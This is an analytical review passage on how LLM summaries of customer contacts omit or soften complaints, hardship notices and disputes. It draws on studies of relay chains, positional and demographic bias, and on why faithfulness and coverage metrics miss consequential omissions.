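### Summaries of summaries

The next note on an account may draw on the last one. A briefing before a call condenses several earlier notes, and a manager's report condenses thousands. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, measured what repeated condensing does to a text. They gave a language model a 195-word news article and told it to share the important parts with another AI agent, which received the same instruction, and so on through 100 relays. They ran the chain 100 times.

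Of the 26 tracked details, 34% survived on average, and most of the loss came within the first 20 relays. The name of the city always survived, but quotations mostly disappeared, and claims and hedged statements had a half-life of a single relay. Telling the last model to write for a human reader restored almost none of the lost details. In a separate test, relaying weakened emotion, especially morally charged negative emotion. People who read the relayed texts found them more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts.

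No firm passes a note through 100 models, so the early losses are the ones that matter. A customer's allegation that a fee was not hers is more like the claims than like the name of the city. But the researchers used only one model and one general instruction, and a prompt that asked for complaints might have kept more complaints.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) separates the harm of condensing once from that of condensing repeatedly. Six models played small text games whose rules they had to work out. In one arrangement, eight agents played one round each, leaving the next agent a note of up to 300 characters based on the previous note and their own round. In another, a single agent played all eight rounds and kept its full history.

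All six models learned less in the chain of notes. For the two strongest models, most of the loss came from writing notes from earlier notes. In the ten games where each of these two lost the most, letting the note writer see the full record of every round recovered 70% of the loss for one model and 82% for the other, with the same 300-character limit. Asking for a different kind of note, such as a list of what was confirmed and what was still open, helped little, while allowing a longer note helped more.

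A fact missing from one note appeared in the next only about 15% of the time, while a correct fact carried over almost 90% of the time. Handing over did no harm in itself, since new agents that received the complete record did about as well as the one that had played throughout. In games that the strongest models solved within two rounds, the chain lost almost no performance.

Liu does not claim that the loss would be the same size in real work. The problem is probably worse with customer records, because an agent can recover a missing remark only if the customer repeats it or someone opens the source, whereas a player can rediscover a missing rule by continuing to play.

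The finding fits complaints that build up over several contacts, such as the invented caller's three missed call-backs. Each one might seem too minor to mention in the summary of that contact. A system that updates a running note would then have no record of the first two, while a system that reread all the transcripts could count all three.

### What handwritten notes leave out

AI summaries should be judged against the notes agents used to type, but there is little evidence for that comparison. The Airbnb graders found the model's notes more complete than the agents' notes, though they checked only for what the next agent would need. There seems to be no published count of how often agent-typed notes omit complaints, hardship or disputes.

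Chains of people may do better than the chains in Liu's games. Liu describes an earlier experiment in which people left messages for one another about unfamiliar video games, and those chains learned about as fast as individuals who kept playing. But the two experiments used different games, and many of Liu's took more than one round to understand.

Unlike a model, an agent may have a motive to leave out a complaint about their own conduct. But the agent heard the call and may remember the missing remark when a colleague asks. What agents leave out of their own notes also varies from one agent to another, so a reviewer can notice that one team logs far fewer complaints than the rest. If every team uses the same model and prompt, a fault in either can lower the count for all of them, and comparing teams will not reveal it.

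## Why do summarisers leave out such remarks, and whose remarks are lost?

Experiments have linked omissions and distortions in AI summaries to tight length limits, the position of a remark in the source, changes of tone and errors in speech recognition. Other likely causes have not been tested directly, including the most obvious explanation for the invented call, which is that the caller's three remarks were short, indirect and off the subject she rang about. Most of the experiments used news, scientific papers or political debates, so they show how the models tend to behave but not how many customer remarks a firm should expect to lose.

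### Short remarks off the main subject

The payment date probably took up most of the call, because the caller and the agent had to settle the new date, the reason for it and the first bill it would affect. Her other remarks took a sentence each. If the agent did not respond to any of them, a model that judges importance partly by how much of the conversation concerns a subject would rank them low.

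If models do choose this way, a summariser will tend to leave out the same remarks that the agent missed. An agent who had noticed the bereavement would have asked about it, which would have given the model more conversation to summarise. An agent who missed it is also unlikely to notice that the draft note leaves it out.

The caller's wording may have made the omission more likely, because she never said "complaint", "hardship" or "dispute". To recognise why her heating matters to a credit card company, a model has to infer that she might miss a payment.

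Data from real calls fit this explanation without proving it. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues point out that a turn as short as "I don't consent" can be legally binding. They sorted the turns in each call into categories, by length and other features, and checked which categories also appeared in the summary. On average, summaries covered 87% of the turn-length categories in a call, so some used nothing from turns of a particular length, but the figure does not show whether those were the short ones. Summaries covered only 62% of the categories for repetition, which can be a sign of frustration.

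### Templates and length limits

A template with headings such as "issue" and "resolution" encourages a summariser to pick one problem and record how it ended. The payment date fits these headings well and comes with a reason, the day her pay arrives, so nothing in the note suggests that she might also be short of money.

NatWest's prompt covers more topics, but Gupta and colleagues report that its summaries must emphasise the two most important actions. The agent in the invented call changed the date and promised an email, so those would be the two actions emphasised. The bereavement could go under "soft facts" and the fee under the customer's questions, but no theme clearly covers the missed call-backs.

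Some evidence suggests that the instructions matter. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues wrote a prompt aimed at the gaps they had found, which raised average coverage by up to 5.87% across nine models. Some of the omissions therefore came from the original instructions, but most remained. This did not directly test adding a heading for complaints or hardship.

Length limits are a stronger explanation, since models add lower-ranked information only as a summary gets longer. In the Observe.AI study, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite compressed calls by about 41 to 1 and covered 78% of the categories, while Llama 3.3 70B compressed them by 17 to 1 and covered 82%. The difference looks small partly because a summary that keeps one date and drops four others still counts as covering dates. However, a longer summary is not always more complete. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, compressed calls by only 11 to 1 and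 covered 80%.

A length limit would not explain why Summary A omits the three remarks. The summary has 51 words, and including all three would add about 30, keeping the total below NatWest's limit for a short call.

### Position in the source

LLMs often use material in the middle of a long input less well than material at either end. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this affects summaries. The researchers used six collections of texts, including scientific papers and news articles. They took 100 examples from each of five collections, and six models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, summarised them. Most of these examples consisted of five documents or sections. The sixth collection had 100 documents per example, and for this one the researchers used existing summaries from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus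 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The researchers used a checking model to score how well each document supported each sentence of a summary, and credited the sentence to the document that supported it best. In four of the collections, sentences about the first and last documents were generally more faithful than those about the middle ones, so the scores formed a U shape. These scores reflect errors in what the summaries said. A separate analysis of coverage, which is closer to omission, showed either the same U shape or a preference for the beginning.

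Wan and colleagues also moved the most important document to the beginning, middle or end of the input. The table gives the faithfulness of the resulting summaries, in per cent.

| Source texts | Average length in words | Important document first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 805 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Medical papers | 2,850 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
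| News articles | 4,926 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Scientific papers | 5,826 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Collections of 100 documents | 87,913 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Position clearly matters, but "lost in the middle" is too simple a description of its effect. The middle was the worst position in only two of the five collections. In the two sets of full papers it was slightly better than the other positions, although moving a paper's sections also disrupts its argument. With 100 documents, the end was by far the best position.

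Newer models can show the effect too. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 debates from the European Parliament. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speech from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the result with the original. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 represented early speakers best. Two smaller models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured the last speakers and left out many in the middle entirely. GPT-5 was the least affected.

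Cunningham and colleagues found that an instruction to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly reduce the bias, but summarising each speech separately and then combining the results did. Wan and colleagues had less success with a similar method, which made their summaries less faithful. The results may differ because Cunningham and colleagues broke each speech down into issues, positions, arguments and proposals, but the two teams also measured different things.

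Most bank calls are shorter than these debates. The typical NatWest transcript is closest in length to the scientific abstracts, for which the models mainly favoured the beginning. NatWest calls longer than 15 minutes have transcripts of about 3,500 words or more, and Wan and colleagues found the U shape in texts of that length.

In the Observe.AI study, the researchers divided each call into parts, and the summaries drew on 98% of them, so they rarely skipped a whole part. But one sentence was enough for a part to count, so a summary could use the middle of a call and still omit a complaint made there. A remark's position is probably a minor cause of the omissions in Summary A, but it could matter more in an hour-long call or a thick case file.

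### Changes of tone and lost qualifications

Experiments also bear on softening, in which a summary keeps a remark but weakens it. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four small or older models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews. Another model classified every source and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the classification changed between source and summary in 21.86% of cases.

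Depending on the model, 9% to 13% of all the news summaries turned a negative interview neutral, while 7% to 9% turned a neutral one negative. The review summaries shifted towards neutral much more often than away from it, mostly by toning down praise. Fewer than 3% of summaries in either set turned a negative text positive. The main risk for complaints is therefore that a summary makes them sound neutral, as in "gave feedback", rather than positive.

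Models can also exaggerate dissatisfaction. In one example from Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, the summary amplifies the customer's annoyance and plays down their later satisfaction. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) tested 27 summarisation models on news and found that LLM summaries often had more framing (selective emphasis and omission) than those written by people.

Summarisers may be especially likely to leave out painful personal events. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had three small open models summarise 154 interviews in which Americans described the main chapters of their lives. Three psychology students who read eight of the interviews in full found that the summaries repeatedly left out or glossed over emotional events. Summaries of one interview consistently omitted a brother's death. In another interview, a woman spoke at length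 about being molested as a child, and the summary did not mention it. The researchers suggest that safety training, which teaches models to avoid harmful content, may be partly responsible, but they did not test this.

The woman in the molestation case had not mentioned the abuse just in passing, so the brevity of the mention cannot explain its omission. But the prompt asked the models to focus on how people find meaning in life and to list their core values, which may have encouraged uplifting summaries. The evidence on omissions is also informal. The students at first assumed that the summaries covered the whole interview instead of one section, so the researchers dropped their formal questions about omissions and relied on written comments, excluding those affected by the misunderstanding.

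Summaries can also drop the words that limit a statement. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries from 10 LLMs with the original scientific texts. It also compared LLM summaries directly with summaries written by people, and found that the odds of an overly broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the LLMs. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

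A summary could lose a hardship notice in a similar way. If a borrower said, "I can pay this month, but not after that," a note that she could pay would omit the part that matters under Australian law. Summarising the invented caller's remark as "Customer mentioned household bills" would likewise keep the subject but omit the bereavement and her statement that she could not pay for everything.

### Errors in speech recognition

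The summariser works from a transcript, so it cannot recover what the speech recogniser has lost. In *Can Small-Scale LLMs Balance Content Accuracy and Speaker Faithfulness*, Abrougui, Lechien and colleagues (2026) tested small models (up to 8 billion parameters) on French debates. Errors in the transcripts made the summaries significantly less accurate and harder to read. Training the models further on clean text from a related field made them more robust.

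Short remarks are vulnerable to such errors. The caller mentions her payment date several times, so the model can work it out even if the recogniser garbles one mention. But she says only once that the fee was not hers. If the recogniser drops the word "not", the transcript shows her accepting the fee, and even a faithful summary would repeat the mistake.

The recogniser can also attribute words to the wrong speaker. NatWest prompts the LLM to correct the speaker labels, which should help, but a wrong correction could make a customer's complaint look like a comment by the adviser.

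### Do omissions fall evenly?

Summaries may omit more remarks from some customers than from others. The clearest evidence comes from social care in England. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), a London School of Economics study, used a London council's written assessments of older people's needs. An LLM produced a second version of each assessment with the person's gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" or the reverse. Automatic checks excluded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in number and length, leaving 617.

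Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, both from 2024, and two 2019 models, BART and T5, summarised both versions at six length settings. The versions differed only in gender, so any consistent difference between their summaries had to come from the summariser. The table shows how often words on three themes appeared in the Gemma and Llama 3 summaries.

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
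|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Gemma used 5% more words about physical health for men than for women, and 8% more about mental health. Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in themes, word choice or sentiment, and T5 showed none in themes. BART used about 6% more subjective language, such as "rude", for men.

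Some individual summaries differed more than the averages suggest. In one pair, Gemma wrote that the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Gemma used the word "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men. It was also more likely to begin a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes...") and to say that a woman was managing "despite" her difficulties.

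Rickman also checked whether Gemma had invented illnesses for men. A search for 54 medical terms found only 18 invented diagnoses in the four models' 29,616 summaries, so the gap came mainly from omission. The study did not measure whether anyone would have received less care. The notes were short, at 200 to 500 words, and both newer models were small. But Gemma and Llama 3 were similar in size and released in the same year, so a firm cannot assume that a recent model avoids the problem or that every model has it.

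A summariser with Gemma's tendencies might write that the invented caller was managing her payments despite a recent bereavement, which would present her hardship notice as reassurance.

The direction of the bias can vary. In the study of life stories, the psychology students rated the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries at 3.54 out of 4 for women and 2.71 for men, the opposite of what Rickman's results for Gemma might suggest. The same model scored 3.33 for white interviewees and 2.92 for Black interviewees, but a smaller Llama model did better for Black interviewees. The study used only eight interviews, so these differences could easily reflect the particular people chosen.

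#### Language, accent and dialect

In the European Parliament debates, the two Claude models represented English speeches more faithfully than speeches in other languages. The gap remained when the models worked from official English translations, perhaps because the translations had already lost some detail. These politicians were speaking their own languages, so the result is weak evidence about customers who speak English as a second language.

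Evidence on dialect is also indirect. Subbiah and colleagues cite earlier research in which LLMs interpreted the English of white Americans better than African American English. In their study, summaries by the model Qwen 2.5 7B were less close in meaning to the interviews with Black men than to those with any other group. The researchers had expected such a gap. But in one case, summaries by the two Llama models were also less close for white women than for white men, which dialect would not explain.

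A customer's accent could cause remarks to be lost before the LLM receives any text. If a firm's speech recogniser makes more mistakes with some accents, customers with those accents will have more of their remarks lost, however fair the summariser is. They may also have to repeat themselves more often, and the summary may then drop the repetition.

#### When the wording of a complaint changes the decision

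The way people write can also affect what an AI system does with their complaint. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested automated decisions, not summaries. Two LLMs, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote consumer finance complaints from a US government database. They used 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, education, social status and places. Three AI systems then decided whether each complaint deserved no action, a non-monetary remedy or money.

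On 1,000 complaints that Priest had held back for the final test, versions written in the styles of older, college-educated and higher-status writers received slightly more generous remedies. The groups differed by at most half a percentage point in how often they received money. Individual decisions varied more, with two versions of the same complaint receiving different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. For 23% of complaints, GPT-5-mini's decision about money was not the same across all 36 versions.

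Some rewrites changed the facts despite the instructions. Two other models checked a sample and flagged material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of rewrites. Excluding the flagged rewrites hardly affected how often the decisions differed, so changed facts do not seem to be the main reason for the differences.

A summary also rewords the complaint. If a firm used summaries to decide complaints, the summariser's choice of words could change some outcomes even when it kept every fact. Losing a fact would probably matter far more, because the systems in Priest's tests responded at least 49 times as strongly to changes in the relevant facts as to the writer's style.

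## Do faithfulness metrics notice what is missing?

Faithfulness metrics mostly miss omissions because they check only what the summary says. Coverage metrics start from the source, so they can detect omissions. But unless someone specifies which facts matter, a missing hardship notice lowers the score no more than a missing detail about a direct debit.

### Scoring two summaries of the same call

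Most of these metrics are versions of three formulas:

- Precision = facts in the summary that the source supports ÷ all facts in the summary
- Recall = relevant facts that the summary includes ÷ all relevant facts in the source
- Weighted recall = total weight of the relevant facts that the summary includes ÷ total weight of all relevant facts in the source

Precision measures faithfulness, and recall measures coverage. Weighted recall is Σ*wᵢcᵢ* ÷ Σ*wᵢ*, where *wᵢ* is the weight of fact *i*, and *cᵢ* is 1 if the summary includes that fact and 0 otherwise. When all weights are equal, this is ordinary recall.

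Summary A has only the nine routine facts from the invented call. Summary B, below, has all three consequential facts and six of the routine ones. It leaves out the security check, the day her pay arrives and the direct debit.

> Customer asked to move her payment date (1) from the 3rd (2) to the 17th (3). Agent made the change during the call (4). It applies from the June bill (5). Agent will email confirmation (6). Customer complained that for the third time nobody had rung her back (7). Since her husband died, she cannot cover both this bill and her heating (8). She says a fee in March was not hers (9).

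| Measure | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 9/9 = 1 | 9/9 = 1 |
| Recall | 9/12 = 0.75 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Weighted recall, with a weight of 10 for each consequential fact and 1 for each routine fact | 9/39 = 0.23 | 36/39 = 0.92 |

Only the last measure distinguishes the two summaries, although the complaints, hardship and disputes teams could act on Summary B but not Summary A.

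### Word overlap

ROUGE, which dates from 2004, compares a machine's summary with a reference summary written by a person. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts how many of the reference's words also appear in the machine's summary. ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of consecutive words.

ROUGE registers the loss of a complaint only if the person who wrote the reference recorded it. Suppose the reference is an agent's note that reads, "Moved payment date from 3rd to 17th." Summaries A and B each contain six of those seven words, all except "moved", so both have a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.86. If the agent had also noted the March fee, Summary B would score higher than Summary A.

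More reference summaries help, but firms rarely have them. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) compared metrics with expert ratings of news summaries, including ratings of relevance, meaning how well the summary selected important content. ROUGE-1's correlation with the relevance ratings was 0.36 with 11 human references for each article and 0.19 with one.

Cachola and colleagues tested whether metrics can distinguish partial summaries from complete ones. They rebuilt summaries of scientific papers one sentence at a time, which should have raised the scores. ROUGE scores tended to fall instead, and no reference-based metric passed reliably. The researchers suggest that ROUGE's adjustment for length favoured short fragments. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their description of the test, because if they rebuilt the reference itself, each added sentence should have increased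 the overlap. The result is better evidence that ROUGE can behave unpredictably than that it always favours omissions.

BERTScore compares words by meaning, so "rang" can match "phoned", but at Airbnb it was little better at detecting omissions. Wu and colleagues had no reference summaries, so they compared each note with the full conversation. Fine-tuning raised their model's completeness, as scored by an LLM judge, from 0.585 to 0.842, but its BERTScore rose only from 0.565 to 0.569. They now treat BERTScore only as a supplementary measure.

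### Metrics that start from the summary

An entailment model predicts whether one text supports, contradicts or has no bearing on another. Faithfulness metrics such as SummaC (2022) use an entailment model to compare each sentence of the summary with the source, then combine the results into one score.

If the summariser drops a sentence, the checker has one fewer to score, and the average can rise. Suppose an entailment model gives 0.95 to each routine statement in the invented call but 0.80 to each consequential one, because the note rephrases what the customer said in passing. Summary A, which leaves out the consequential statements, would average 0.95, and Summary B, which includes them, would average 0.90. A firm that chose its summariser by this score could choose one that leaves out remarks that need interpretation.

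Question-answering metrics generate questions from the summary. QAGS, from 2020, bases its questions on names and similar details, then checks whether the summary and the source give the same answers. From Summary A it might generate "What is the new payment date?" It would not generate a question about the husband's death, because Summary A does not mention it.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and measures the share of them that a trusted source supports. The researchers tested it on biographies written by language models, with Wikipedia as the source. Human checkers gave ChatGPT's biographies a score of 58%.

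FActScore gives every fact the same weight. Min and colleagues state that it measures precision but not recall, and that a model can score higher by writing fewer facts. They also found that facts near the end of a biography were less often correct, so a model could raise its score by stopping early.

The score also excludes prompts that the model declines to answer, and ChatGPT declined 14% of them. A bank that followed the same rule would exclude calls with no summary, which at NatWest include every call under three minutes.

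FActScore is still in use. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the assumption that all facts are equally important.

### Metrics that start from the source

A checker can also run an entailment test in reverse, testing whether the summary supports a fact from the source. A fact that the summary omits should fail this test.

The reversed test can be weak in practice. Karkehabadi and colleagues used 80 pairs of meeting summaries that differed in whether they included a particular fact. A small entailment model had an AUROC of 0.640. AUROC is the probability that the checker gives a higher omission score to a randomly chosen summary without the fact than to a randomly chosen summary with it, so guessing would score 0.5. Counting how many of the fact's words appeared in the summary scored 0.609.

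#### Questions and key facts

Scialom and colleagues introduced QuestEval, a metric that uses questions generated from both the source and the summary. For recall, it estimates the probability that each question from the source can be answered from the summary. It then averages these probabilities, giving more weight to questions that a second model scores as important. That model was trained to score importance using the questions that summaries on news sites had answered.

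Experts' relevance ratings were higher when a larger share of the questions were important and answered (a correlation of 0.38), and lower when a larger share were important but unanswered (−0.34). Answering unimportant questions was almost unrelated to the ratings (−0.06).

QuestEval would need changes before it could find consequential omissions in calls, because its weights reflect what news editors keep. It also builds its questions around nouns and names, which suits "the fee in March" better than "nobody has rung me back". *QFS-Composer* (2026), which covers summaries in languages with fewer digital resources, still uses both QAGS and QuestEval.

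Other coverage metrics start with a list of facts that the summary should contain. In the Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau published in 2004, several people summarise the same source, and each fact's weight is the number of people who included it. A machine summary's score is the total weight of its facts divided by the highest total possible for the same number of facts. If four agents wrote notes on the invented call, the payment date might have a weight of 4 and the March fee a weight of 1. If none of them recorded the missed call-backs, that complaint would not be on the list.

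*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses an LLM to compare a summary with a list of "key facts". Its completeness score is recall, the share of listed key facts that appear in the summary. It scores faithfulness separately, as the share of the summary's sentences without an error.

On news summaries, FineSurE's completeness scores correlated with human scores at 0.69 when people wrote the key facts and at 0.57 when GPT-4 extracted them. ROUGE-1's correlation was 0.48, so much of FineSurE's advantage came from people deciding what mattered. Song and colleagues say people are best placed to decide this because they understand the priorities of different fields.

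#### What researchers use now

Recent metrics keep these designs but use LLMs for more of the steps, and often report completeness and faithfulness separately. *TracSum* (2025), on medical texts, splits a reference summary into individual claims and measures how many the machine's summary supports. *Don't Scroll Back* (2026), on summarising conversations as they unfold, measures completeness by sentence and faithfulness by atomic fact.

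Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, compared three ways to find missing facts:

- Split the response and the source texts into atomic statements, then test which of the source's statements the response supports.
- Generate questions from both, answer them from each text, and compare the answers.
- Give an LLM both texts and ask it directly which facts are covered and which are missing.

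The third and simplest method was surprisingly effective, although its results were less detailed and less robust. The first method can take a lot of computation. It needs 43,400 comparisons for a summary with nine statements and a source with 200 relevant ones.

The first two methods also discard source material that seems irrelevant to the user's request, which could be dangerous for customer records. If the request was to summarise why the customer rang, the filter might discard all three consequential remarks in the invented call. Summary A would then be scored against only the nine routine facts and get 9/9.

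Some metrics count supported facts regardless of which facts they are. Dejl and colleagues describe one that divides the number of supported facts by a target number, *K*, and caps the score at 1. If *K* were 9, Summaries A and B would both score 1.

### What happens when the key fact disappears

The clearest test of these metrics comes from question answering. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues built a test set called VITALERRORS from 6,733 queries for *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025). GPT-4o answered each query in a paragraph, then wrote two altered versions, one omitting the most important piece of information and one falsifying it. For example, when the question was which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the first altered answer described his life as a warrior without mentioning the Apache, and the second said he was a leader of the Sioux.

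The researchers scored all three versions with FActScore and "nugget recall". A nugget is a piece of information that a good answer should contain. GPT-4o drew the nuggets from reference documents and labelled each one "vital" or "okay". The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Measure | Type of query | Original answer | Key information missing | Key information wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
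| FActScore | Open-ended | 83.6 | 83.6 | 78.8 |
| FActScore | Single answer | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Recall of all nuggets | Open-ended | 24.4 | 18.6 | 23.2 |
| Recall of all nuggets | Single answer | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Recall of vital nuggets | Open-ended | 40.9 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| Recall of vital nuggets | Single answer | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |

Removing the key information had almost no effect on FActScore, even though it cut the average number of separate claims in the open-ended answers from 29 to 20. Recall did fall, and for questions with a single answer, the recall of vital nuggets fell by nearly half.

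An average can reveal a problem across thousands of answers without showing which ones are faulty. Wanner and colleagues also tried flagging any answer that missed at least one vital nugget. For questions with a single answer, this flagged 68% of the answers without the key information and 54% of the originals. Some of the originals may have been incomplete, but there would still have been too many flags for a reviewer to rely on.

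Since GPT-4o wrote the answers, made the edits, chose the nuggets and did the scoring, any blind spot in that model could affect every stage. The material also differs from customer calls because each answer responds to a question, and that question determines which information is vital. The invented caller asked about her payment date, and Summary A would look complete if judged against that question alone.

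### Who decides what a fact is worth?

The results for Summaries A and B depend on giving consequential facts more weight, and readers can fairly object that someone chose that weight. Wanner and colleagues face the same difficulty and do not settle where such values should come from.

Weights based on the main topic would make matters worse. In *Beyond Precision*, an LLM rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. The formula rescales each rating to a 0-to-1 scale and, in its standard setting, adds the two. If the LLM gave 4 and 4 to each routine fact in the invented call, and 2 and 2 to each remark made in passing, the weights would be 1.5 and 0.5. Summary A, which lost all three consequential remarks, would then score 13.5/15, or 0.90, while Summary B would score 10.5/15, or 0.70.

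Weighting facts by popularity has a similar weakness. *MAD-Fact* (2025) updates the idea behind the Pyramid method by having several powerful models write answers and giving more weight to facts that more of them mention. If all the models tend to skip short remarks, those remarks will get little or no weight.

A firm can't avoid the problem by penalising every omission either. *Focus On Facts* (2026) trained a text-comparison model to give high scores only when nearly all the facts survive. On news summaries, the correlation between the model's scores and expert ratings of faithfulness fell from 0.21 to 0.02. Good summaries leave out most of an article, so the model may have marked down faithful ones for being short.

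The firm's legal duties are a better basis for the weights, though they do not supply a number. The next table shows how much the choice of number matters. It adds Summary C, which includes all nine routine facts, the complaint and the disputed fee, but omits the remark about the customer's husband and heating.

| Weight of each consequential fact | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C |
|---|---|---|---|
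| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.68 |

Summary B ranks above Summary A at any weight greater than 1. Its ranking against Summary C depends on the weight, with C ahead at 2 and B ahead at 10. Anyone who prefers C accepts that three routine details can make up for a lost hardship notice.

Equal weighting is also a judgement, because it treats losing the hardship notice as no worse than losing the detail about the direct debit, which few lenders would defend.

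A firm can avoid choosing a number by scoring consequential facts separately. Summary A then includes none of the three, B includes all three and C includes two. Wanner and colleagues did much the same by measuring recall of vital nuggets alone. Someone still has to decide which facts count as consequential, and the answer varies by country. An American card company might argue that none of the three spoken remarks creates a federal duty. On that view, all twelve facts would have the same weight, and A and B would tie again.

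### What Airbnb's completeness score can hide

Airbnb's system measures coverage with a completeness score, which is the average of three yes-or-no items: the customer's issue, the agent's commitments (promised follow-up actions) and the agent's solutions. Two items concern the agent, so a single item has to cover everything the customer raised.

Summary A would pass the solutions check because it records the new payment date. It would probably pass the commitments check too, since Airbnb does not count a promise to send a recap. The result for the customer's issue depends on how the LLM judge applies its instructions to look for all key issues, requests and concerns. Summary A would score two out of three, or 0.67, if the judge penalized the missing remarks, and 1 if it treated the payment date as the only issue.

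The loss almost disappears in an average over many calls. Suppose 20 of 1,000 calls contain a hardship notice, and the summariser omits all 20 notices but its notes are otherwise perfect. Even if the judge catches every omission, those 20 calls score 0.67 and the rest score 1, so the average is 0.993.

The best model's completeness score of 0.842 is similarly hard to interpret. It could mean each item passed in 84% of cases, or that two items always passed and the third passed in only 53%.

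#### An instruction that excuses omissions

Under its instructions, the judge must answer "Yes" for commitments if the summary does not mention any, and the same rule applies to solutions. A summary that included only one of two promises could therefore fail, while one that left out both would pass. This may be a drafting mistake, since the instructions for Airbnb's human graders allow "not applicable" only when the conversation itself contains no such information.

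Taken literally, the rules would give a blank note a good score. It would pass two of the three completeness items, for a score of 0.67. It would score 1 for truthfulness because it contains nothing false, and 1 for conciseness, which measures how much shorter the note is than the conversation. Airbnb's overall score is the average of the three, so the blank note would get 0.889, slightly above the 0.885 scored by the best model in the main comparison.

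Nobody would use a blank note, and the judge may not have followed the rule literally, but the same arithmetic affected a real comparison. Airbnb tested its system with and without the second model, which discards bullet points it classifies as trivial. Discarding them shortened notes by 26.5% on average and lowered completeness from 0.901 to 0.868, but the overall score rose from 0.880 to 0.888 because the notes were more concise.

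The discarded points may well have been trivial. But a bereavement would probably count as "customer provides context", the category that the second model recognised least reliably, finding 63% of the examples. Some of the examples it missed may still have stayed in the note, because the working system only decides whether to keep a point and would keep one that it mistook for another useful category.

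Wu and colleagues also compared their judge with an expert auditor on 522 cases. The judge's answers about the customer's issue were right 97% of the time, but its recall was only 0.593. Both figures can be correct only if recall refers to a small group of cases, presumably the summaries that failed, so the judge seems to have missed about four in ten of the summaries that did not fully capture the issue. Human graders had a similar recall, 0.630, but raised more false alarms.

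The measures Airbnb used after launch would not fill this gap. It tracked handling time, agents' satisfaction and whether customers would recommend the company, all of which can look good even when summaries omit a few serious remarks.

The judge's instructions give examples of details too important to leave out, including parties, allergies and concerns about reviews. A bank could list bereavement, missed payments and disputed charges in the same way.

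### What faithfulness metrics do catch

Faithfulness metrics are still necessary because a colleague who reads a false statement may act on it at once, with no reason to open the recording. The disputes team may turn the invented caller away if a summary falsely states that she accepted the March fee, and the lender may pursue her for money she does not have if the summary falsely states that she can manage her payments.

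Summaries also still contain enough false statements to matter. Airbnb's LLM judge gave the company's best model 0.996 for truthfulness, but human graders gave an earlier version 0.92 in English, 0.90 in Spanish and 0.88 in French. Agents' own notes scored between 0.78 and 0.83.

Automatic checks are better developed for this kind of error. On news summaries, FineSurE classified sentences as containing a factual error or not with a balanced accuracy of 86% (the average of its success rates on sentences with and without errors). In VITALERRORS, falsifying the key information did lower FActScore, though the drop of 5 to 6 points is modest for an answer that gets the main point wrong.

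A summary can also get recall credit for a false statement, because QuestEval's recall measures whether the summary can answer a question, regardless of whether the answer is right. A note that the customer "accepted a fee in March" would get credit for answering "In which month was the fee?", although it reverses what she said. Scialom and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and their precision score is meant to catch such errors.

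A faithfulness check can catch an omission if the summariser has to state when something is absent. If Summary A had a complaint field and the summariser wrote "none", a checker could compare that false statement with the call. The checker would still have to recognise that a remark about three missed call-backs is a complaint.

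## What have tests built for omission found?

Tests built for omission find missing information that faithfulness metrics miss, but their estimates of how much is missing vary widely. Each test needs a rule for which facts a summary should have kept, and researchers have based these rules on human-written summaries, simulated diagnoses, clinicians' past notes and judgments by AI models. Most recent tests use medical records. No public test appears to measure how often summaries of customer contacts omit complaints, hardship notices or disputes.

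### Comparing a summary with one written by a person

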